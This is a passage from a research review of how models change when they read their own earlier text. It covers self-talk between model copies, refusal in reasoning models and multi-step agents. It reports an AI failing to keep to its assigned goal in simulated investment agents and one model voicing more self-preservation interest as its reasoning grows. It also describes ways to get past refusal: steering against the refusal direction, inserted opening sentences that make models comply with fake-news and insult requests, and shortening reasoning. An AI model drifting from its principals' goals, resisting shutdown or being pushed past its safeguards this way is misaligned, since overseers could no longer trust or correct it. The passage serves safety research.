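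On average, the two models' endpoints were 23.6% closer together when they talked to each other than when each talked to itself. Since all these debates had the same number of turns, length cannot explain why a model's endpoint changed depending on its partner. The partner's text must have had an effect, much as text from another writer did in the replay experiments.

### Later models

Some models besides Claude also reach the spiritual end state, but others mostly do not. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models exchange 60 messages with a copy of itself, starting with "Hello!" and a prompt that left them free to discuss anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test, judged which of six phases each stage of the conversations belonged to. The last two phases correspond to spiritual bliss. Claude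 Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not get that far.

Other models behave differently. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two copies of GPT-5.2 told to talk about anything drafted successive versions of a "Growth Contract" and asked each other to fill in its fields. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of tests on later Claude models, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). If these figures are right, the end state can change from one generation to the next, and a safety test of one model's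 self-conversations may be of little use for predicting its successor's.

### Could a short prompt do the same?

Lopez-Sola and colleagues come closest to a short-prompt control. They placed finished conversations in six models' contexts and then asked survey questions about the nature of the world. For comparison, they gave the models only the conversations' opening prompt. The full conversation changed more answers than the prompt alone, so the model's own text had an effect beyond the prompt's.

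However, a different short text had some of the same effects as the conversations. In another part of the study, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care made the models more likely to say that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that events are determined. These were also among the largest changes after the conversations. The overlap is only in survey answers, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked these questions after just one conversation per model.

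The content of the conversation may not matter much for some effects. Models gave safe answers to harmful requests more often after talking to themselves, especially after conversations that ended in bliss. But the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the other conversations, and for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also reduced the number of harmful answers.

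The early phase, at least, does not seem to need a second copy. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that simple prompts that kept the model's attention on its own processing led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe having experiences. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, internal features related to deception and role-play controlled these claims. The paper compares the result to Claude's spiritual conversations, but claims about experience are quite different from the emoji and silence that appear later in those conversations.

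Anthropic, Ko and Geiping, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues all based their findings on text, using word counts, embeddings, survey answers and judges' labels. None of them recorded activations while a model talked to itself, so it remains unclear whether the late phase is a new internal state or the one a model is usually in when it writes mystical poetry.

The missing comparison would be easy to run on an open model. Many of the late messages are only a few words long, so an ordinary user could send one to a fresh copy as the first message. The copy would probably reply in the same style, because models readily imitate their context. Researchers could then compare its activations with those of a copy that had the full conversation, and ask both an unrelated question, such as one about tax. If only the copy with the long history kept writing in fragments about eternity, the last message alone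 would not have been enough to reproduce its state.

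## Refusal during extended reasoning

Reasoning models can build up a long context of their own text without a conversation partner. Before they answer, they write a chain of thought that can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, in a part of the context where an ordinary user cannot write.

A chat model without a chain of thought starts its answer directly after the request, and an opening such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can" largely determines the rest of the answer. This is why Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction at the few template tokens between the request and the answer. In a reasoning model, whether it refuses or complies can be determined before it starts to reason, at any sentence of the reasoning, or only when it begins the answer.

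### Where the decision falls

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for this point in four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, or training on text that a larger model wrote. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the third is Qwen3-8B. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, learned through reinforcement learning. Its training included deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and apply them to the request.

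For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, every model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers after each chain. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The reasoning affected the scores, which varied less among answers that followed the same chain. Holding the chain fixed reduced their average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in gpt-oss-20b.

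Part of this drop would appear even if the reasoning had no influence. If 1 of the 25 answers to a prompt complies purely by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20. Four of the five groups then have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within groups is 0.08, a drop of 59%. The averages for the three distilled models dropped by less than this, 38% to 49%, so by themselves they are weak evidence that the reasoning has an influence. The 93% drop in gpt-oss-20b is too large to explain this way.

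Results for single prompts are better evidence that the chain of thought largely determines whether a model refuses. When asked for a fake news story that would cause panic, R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused in all ten answers after each of two chains of thought and complied in all ten after each of three others. If every answer were a coin flip, five groups of five answers would all be unanimous for about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts for this model, and at least 32 for gpt-oss-20b, where answers after the same chain of thought nearly all agreed but different chains led to different outcomes.

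On 32 such prompts per model, they cut the chains after one sentence, after two, and so on, and let the model finish the text ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the ten outcomes agreed early, often after one sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, agreement grew gradually over the whole chain. The researchers suggest that distillation might produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as deliberation. The two models also differ in size, which could also explain the result.

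### One opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took opening sentences from the chains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, inserted one at the start of the reasoning, and had the model generate 15 continuations. They did the same with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores.

| Request | How the inserted sentence begins | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
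| Create a hoax website | "the user is asking me to create" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Create a hoax website | "I need to create" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Write insults about a classmate | "the user is asking for help" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Write insults about a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Invent a scandal about a politician | "I'm trying to help this user" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invent a scandal about a politician | "I'm trying to write a fake story" | 0.81 | 0.88 |

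In these examples, the models refuse after a sentence that mentions a user with a request, and tend to comply after one that treats the task as their own. The pattern is not perfect, since "I need to help this person" led to a score of 0.32 on the scandal request. The compliant opening in the classmate example also leaves out the word "insulting".

These sentences are off-policy text for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but they had broadly the same effect on it as on the model that wrote them. A sentence's content evidently matters more than which of the two models wrote it, though both models learned from the same teacher and may have picked up the same associations from it.

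The experiment also serves as a kind of short-prompt control. For prompts where the model could initially either refuse or comply, about twenty tokens of reasoning were enough to settle the outcome, so these models do not need a long chain of thought to become compliant. The opening is chosen at random, and the rest of the reasoning follows it.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

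If the text of the reasoning helps determine whether a model refuses, changing the activations alone should work less well than in a chat model. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning, and typically reduced their performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the contributions of text and activations in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction at the last template token after the instruction. To steer the model towards compliance, they subtracted a multiple of this direction at one layer and every token position. They tested 100 JailbreakBench requests that the model refuses without steering. They used greedy decoding, so each request has one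 outcome per condition.

| Reasoning in the context | Compliance without steering | Compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | 0% | 39% |
| None | Not reported | 70% |
| Written under steering | 48% | 94% |

In the condition that gave 39%, Yang and colleagues kept the chain of thought from the ordinary run, which had led to a refusal, and steered the model only while it wrote the final answer. The effect varied by layer, and 39% was the highest rate. A different direction, taken from the end of the reasoning, gave 43%. The steered model therefore still refused in most cases with the original reasoning in its context.

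For the 70% condition, they removed the chain of thought, so the steered model answered directly. They conclude that the original reasoning had been counteracting the steering by rebuilding the refusal signal. The table lacks the control for this claim, the compliance rate with neither reasoning nor steering. If the model complies more whenever it skips its reasoning, steered or not, that alone could explain the rise from 39% to 70%.

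Results from another group make that unlikely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested the same model without steering. It failed to refuse 65.0% of HarmBench requests with reasoning on and 10.2% with reasoning off. Skipping the reasoning made this model safer, so the steering probably caused the rise. These figures also show that the 0% baseline in the steering experiment describes the 100 requests used there, not the model's safety in general.

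The 94% rate came from steering the model throughout both its new reasoning and its answer. In the examples that Yang and colleagues read, the steered reasoning left out the ethical objections that the ordinary reasoning stressed. They did not check this in every case, or test whether deleting the ethical sentences alone would make the model comply.

Finally, they put the reasoning written under steering into the context and switched the steering off. The model complied with 48% of the requests. (The paper's abstract speaks of retaining 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate itself, or about half of 94%.)

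In this last condition, the steering vector changed the model's activations, which led it to write different tokens. Those tokens stayed in the context after the vector was removed, and the activations they produced without steering led the model to comply in about half of the cases. Text written under steering can therefore reproduce part of the steering's effect even without the vector.

This is consistent with the theorem by Mishra and colleagues that almost no steered state can be produced exactly by a prompt. With the steering off, text alone produces every activation, and the theorem implies that each one differs from the steered activation at the same position. Compliance requires only that the model reach a region of states with a similar effect on behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not report how far the rebuilt activations extend along the refusal direction, so it is unclear how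 close these activations came to the steered ones.

The rates also suggest that the text and the vector act on the same quantity. Alone, one succeeds on 39% of the requests and the other on 48%. Together they would succeed on 68% if their effects were independent, and on 87% if they worked on entirely different requests. The measured rate is 94%, so at least seven requests needed both. This is possible under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which adds the effects of steering and context as log odds. Given these three measured rates, the formula implies a starting rate of about 4%, close to the measured 0%.

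These calculations rest on one model and on Yang and colleagues' classifier, which agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers. The difference between 39% and 43% therefore means little, but the difference between 48% and 94% is far too large to be classifier error. Some of that larger gap may arise because the unsteered model would rarely have written such reasoning itself, a problem with inserted text that Asvin G. and Lindsey warned about. A useful comparison would be compliant reasoning of about the same length from a run without steering.

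### Reasoning on and off

Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that long benign reasoning can weaken the refusal signal, as we would expect from attention dilution. Chen and colleagues' results seem to support the broader claim that reasoning itself undermines refusal. With reasoning, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed to refuse between 32.3% and 70.9% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with between 0.5% and 3.6% without it. The exact rates depend on the judge model, and using a different one raised the distilled Llama's rate from 32.3% to 52.9%.

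Chen and colleagues also limited the length of the reasoning. On StrongREJECT, failures declined fairly steadily as they lowered the limit from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. Length and safety are therefore negatively correlated in their data, though they describe the correlation as positive. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, lowering the limit from 1,024 to 32 tokens made little difference, and failures dropped sharply only when hardly any reasoning was left. One would expect this if the first sentence often decides the outcome, since a 32-token limit usually leaves that sentence intact.

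Because the models refuse harmful requests so well without reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained them to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. A small classifier was trained on the refusals of safer models. Fine-tuning then combined the usual training on example answers with training the reasoning model's activations on the prompt to predict the classifier's output. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failures fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. The model's score on a mathematics competition also fell, from 50.0% to 46.0%, and it refused 11.4% of harmless requests, up from 4.0%. Fine-tuning on the examples alone left 53.6% of the WildJailbreak attacks successful, so most of the improvement on that benchmark came from the training signal on the activations.

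### More effort, more refusals

Other models become safer when they reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest.

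The same study tested many-shot attacks on arithmetic problems. The prompt instructed the model to ignore any text in a marked section, and the attacker filled that section with examples of wrong answers, for instance always 42. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any given number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A few thousand tokens of the model's own reasoning can apparently outweigh many examples supplied by an attacker.

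Reasoning helped much less when an automated attacker rephrased harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a rephrased request may no longer have a clearly harmful purpose, and answering it may not break any rule. They say that resisting an attack requires clear safety rules and a model that can tell instructions from data, knows the rules, and applies them to the case at hand. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps the model apply the rules.

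Deliberative alignment aims to teach models the rules, and the gpt-oss models, which received this training, do benefit from more reasoning effort. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks whose harmful purpose the models had to infer from the context. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b responded safely.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
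|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

At low reasoning effort, the surrounding text made the models refuse much less often, and longer reasoning reversed much of this effect. The chains of thought of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest a reason. In contexts of 16,000 tokens, it complied without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Fu and colleagues caution that this pattern in the reasoning text does not prove what caused the improvement. They also tested newer models such as GPT-5.2, but varied the effort only for gpt-oss.

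In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and when it stopped early, they added "Wait," to keep it going. In one test, they hid an unrelated instruction in a document and told the model in the prompt not to follow instructions in the data. The share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75% as the reasoning got longer. Reasoning length hardly affected how often models refused plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

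Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. On harmful requests, the models' safety scores fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has a probability of at least $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it, a chain of $L$ tokens contains a harmful one with a probability of at least

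$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The risk matters if outsiders can read the reasoning, or if the model calls tools while it reasons. But the bound also applies to a model whose internal state never gets worse, because a longer text has more places where something can go wrong. A falling score of this kind is therefore not evidence that long reasoning brings the model into a less safe region.

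### Longer reasoning and ordinary mistakes

Extended reasoning can also make models worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant probability statements to trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In their chains of thought, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details.

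Longer reasoning was not always the cause of lower accuracy. In one setup, Gema and colleagues asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they didn't set the length, but had the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such decline when the researchers set the length. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better with longer reasoning when they requested it and worse with longer reasoning when they didn't. A model may keep writing because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

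The effect also depends on the task. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests however long the models reasoned, and when models predicted students' grades, a few worked examples removed most of the decline. The study's most safety-relevant result is that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues see a common pattern in which extended reasoning amplifies whatever flawed approach a model already takes.

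### What decides the direction

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the studies vary different things. Chen and colleagues found the largest effect when models went from no reasoning to some. Wu and colleagues started at 100 tokens of reasoning, so they didn't measure that step, and they saw little further change on harmful requests, even though their models included the R1 series. In distilled models, starting to reason seems to cause most of the drop in refusal. The main result that doesn't fit this explanation is the steady decline on StrongREJECT below 1,024 tokens.

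Chains of thought of equal length can also differ in content. *RAPO* (2026) reports that in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning about safety made up a larger share of the chain of thought when the model refused than when an attack succeeded, and that this share shrank as the attacks became more complex. The causation could run either way, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write about safety. But the experiments with inserted sentences and swapped reasoning show that changing the text changes the outcome.

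What a model writes about in its reasoning depends on whether it has a clear rule to apply. In the tests where longer reasoning helped most, the rule came either from the prompt, as in the arithmetic and hidden-instruction experiments, or from training, as with gpt-oss. DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for its distilled models, and a bare harmful request contains no rule. Given such a request, these models tend to reason about how to do the task, and reasoning for longer gives them no new reason to refuse.

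A related hypothesis, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. Under both explanations, gpt-oss should benefit more than a distilled model, so these results cannot distinguish between them. Doing so would require training the same model with and without deliberative alignment and comparing the two versions at several reasoning lengths.

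When reasoning protects a model, attackers have a reason to shorten it. Zaremba and colleagues tried prompts designed to make the o1 models think less, and found o1-mini more vulnerable to them than o1-preview. They note that providers could detect such an attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

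## Agents working from their own earlier output

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop. A reasoning model builds up its own text within one answer, but an agent does so over hundreds or thousands of actions. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test, the model writes a command to run the test. The application runs the command and appends the error message to the context. The model then writes its next action, perhaps an edit to a file.

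An agent's context includes text from outside the model, such as test results, unlike a conversation between two copies of a model. A test passes or fails regardless of what the model predicted. But the model's earlier edits stay on the disk and affect later tool output, so a mistake can reach the model again through the altered files or through its own earlier text in the context.

When the context is nearly full, the application usually has the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. One of the real coding sessions in *ContextEcho* went through six compactions over 9,643 steps, counting messages from both sides, but the user took only 1,242 turns.

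### How errors can compound

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but an agent predicts from text it wrote itself, which can contain kinds of mistakes that are rare in the training text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on its cost in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Suppose that, on the expert's own histories, the learner departs from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then over $T$ steps

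$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. If every error cost only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be just $\varepsilon T$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the two figures are 100 and 0.1. An average error of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The 100 comes from the worst case, in which all of that error falls on the first step. One run in ten then goes wrong at the first step and never recovers, so it is wrong for all 1,000 steps, and the average over all runs is 100 wrong steps per run.

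Real agents may do much better than this. If the agent in the example always recovered within five steps, its errors would add only about 0.5 to the total cost. The bound also assumes that the learner has seen only the expert's histories, but reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that in 2015 Ranzato and colleagues had already proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias.

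Long tasks can also fail often when earlier errors have no influence on later ones, just as longer reasoning has more places for a harmful token. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. The task length at which the success rate drops to $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance at about 693 steps. To test whether a model's history makes it less accurate, researchers have to measure single steps late in a task and vary the errors that came before them.

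### A running total with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that involves no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 7, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21.

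A turn counts as correct if the change from the previous total is right, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make every later turn count as wrong. For example, a model that mistakenly wrote −18 after "chair" would still get the next turn right by answering −11.

In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

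The decline might come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, although the number of turns stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

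Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories, but they were no less affected by errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, whether it consists of correct answers or errors.

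The name "self-conditioning" slightly overstates what the experiment shows, because the model did not write the planted answers. They are off-policy text in the assistant's role, like the examples in a many-shot jailbreak, and Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning. The experiment shows that a record of wrong answers makes further wrong answers more likely, whoever wrote the record.

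Sinha and colleagues measured the model's answers, not its activations, so it is unclear what changes inside the model. The model might be imitating a generally unreliable assistant, or one that is bad only at addition. Asking it an unrelated factual question after a hundred wrong totals would help distinguish these possibilities.

### When the model reasons first

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern and more inclined to solve the task. Or earlier turns may affect the models less because the application removes old reasoning from the context.

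Written reasoning alone does not prevent the decline, since ordinary models that were merely asked to think step by step still became less accurate as errors accumulated. This fits the explanation based on reinforcement learning but doesn't rule out the other explanation. When Sinha and colleagues removed the ordinary models' reasoning from earlier turns, the models stopped reasoning altogether, so that test could not distinguish between the two explanations.

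According to Sinha and colleagues, the reasoning models' chains of thought do not refer back to earlier answers. But a model that ignored the wrong −18 and added up all the words again would get −21, which counts as a mistake under the definition above. Since the reasoning models succeeded, either they took the previous total from the context without mentioning it, or the scoring allowed for planted errors.

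Reasoning had an even larger effect on how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 without reasoning could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Addition belongs to TC⁰, so a transformer could in theory learn to do it in a single pass. Sinha and colleagues describe the limit as a property of current models.

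They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using another group's annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). In one WebShop case, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it failed.

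These percentages are much weaker evidence than the results from planted errors. Sinha and colleagues identified failures in which an agent repeated or built on its mistakes, but repetition can have other causes. An agent that cannot work out the right search terms will fail on its tenth attempt for the same reason it failed on its first, even if the nine failures in its context have no effect on it.

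### Holding on to an assigned goal

An agent can carry out each step correctly and still work towards the wrong goal. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, the agent uses tools to look up and trade stocks. No stock serves both goals, so the agent's purchases show which one it is following.

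The main score is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks, compared with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift score is 0.2. A separate score measures the agent's failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

In one experiment, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. When simply instructed to maximise profits, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Most of the drift disappeared with a stronger prompt that described profit as the "one and only goal" and instructed the agent to ignore emissions.

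The stronger prompt was less effective when the agent had to switch goals partway through. In this version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the switch almost perfectly even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at no longer buying them.

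Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the system prompt caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. With one exception, drift was much lower, so length alone explains little of the drift. This agrees with the persona experiments, in which the subject of a conversation mattered more than the number of turns.

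Arike and colleagues next kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and models that had drifted more in the original test tended to drift more in this one too. They call this only suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns more as the context grows, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

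The drift score also needs to be read with caution because it measures losing a goal and adopting a new one in the same way. An agent that copies random strings cannot call its tools, so it gets the maximum score without having adopted another goal. The test still shows that a long record of replies can override the system prompt.

In a further test, agents continued each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of its own, sometimes did so after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the differences were not significant, and the two models still behaved very differently whichever history they read.

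### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of adverse news and emails. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini after a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

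Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. All the models continued from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have produced a different ranking.

Text from another model can therefore cause drift that a model does not show on its own. But the new agent inherits a portfolio as well as a context. Menon and colleagues used a score based on current holdings:

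$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{right stocks} - \text{wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

Suppose the previous agent has put 80 of 100 dollars into the wrong stocks and 20 into the right ones. The new agent then starts with a score of 0.8. If it buys only the right stocks but sells nothing, its score falls slowly, and over ten quarters it may look as if it is still pursuing the wrong goal.

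In a version of the experiment where the goal changed, most models put new money into stocks that fit the new goal but kept their old investments. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use their whole budget, including current holdings. When the prompt left out this explicit requirement, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered perfectly, so some of what looks like drift may be uncertainty about the instructions.

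An emergency room simulation gives some support to this reading. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the most serious cases first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, nearly all the models returned to the assigned priority, and only Qwen3-235B still departed from it noticeably. An agent can reorder a queue in one step, so a predecessor's mistakes have less lasting effect there than in a portfolio. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task, the smaller number of tools and possible differences in length explain the recovery.

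Researchers could use a short-prompt control to separate the effect of the inherited text from that of the inherited investments. They would give a new agent the same portfolio with a one-sentence explanation and no record of the earlier trades. If this agent also failed to sell, the long history would not be the cause.

Menon and colleagues also tested how agents respond to their own history. An agent pursued profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profits. Claude with reasoning usually switched to reducing emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

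The researchers expected a model's own messages to influence it especially strongly, because earlier studies found that models can recognise and prefer their own output. The test cannot show this, since no agent read an equivalent history written by another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results suggest the opposite, because it followed GPT-4o mini's drift but departed from the behaviour in its own history. However, the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

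Obedience to the system prompt also does not fully explain resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models most easily influenced by an inherited history. Handling an explicit conflict between two instructions is apparently a different problem from handling a long record of actions that conflict with an instruction.

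### Personal questions in a coding session

*ContextEcho* measured how the way a model talks about itself changes after a stretch of coding work. The researchers collected 57 sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two coding agents. At chosen points, they copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy and discarded it after the model answered, so the questions could not affect the session. The 25 questions included whether the model is a person, whether it gets tired and what its favourite programming language is.

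A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3. An answer such as "I don't have personal preferences" got a high score, while an unhedged statement that the model loves Python got 0. The researchers then subtracted the score after the real coding session from the score after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. A positive difference means the coding session made the model less like the standard assistant than the filler did.

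The main comparison tested 23 models on the session with 1,242 user turns, 22 of them at 12 points in it. On the five questions most closely related to coding, the average difference ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. On simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, the difference was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, so the session had not made the models worse at answering questions in general.

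The session came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was off-policy text for nearly all the models. Sonnet 4.5 had a difference of +0.63, lower than those of several models that had not written the session. A session can therefore influence a model that did not write it. The researchers did not test how the other models behave after long sessions of their own.

They describe the effect as drift over long sessions, but their own figures show that it can begin almost immediately. They tested four Claude models on the opening part of the session, with 25 answers for each figure:

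| Steps before the question | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 250 | +0.72 | +0.92 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The table serves as a short-prompt control. In Sonnet 4.5, one step had nearly the same effect as 1,500, and the other two models that changed did so mostly by step 25. This behaviour therefore does not require a long context.

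The effect did not grow later in the session, even when the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the full text. In the main experiments, this lack of growth would be expected, because the models read only about 30,000 characters of the session at a time and older text could not accumulate in their contexts. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real one, so the type of text seems to matter more than the specific history.

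Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations kept models close to their default persona. *ContextEcho* attributes its different result to its much longer sessions, but that explanation is unlikely if 25 steps are enough to produce the result. A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models answered coding questions, whereas *ContextEcho* interrupted the work with questions about the model itself.

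### How large is the change?

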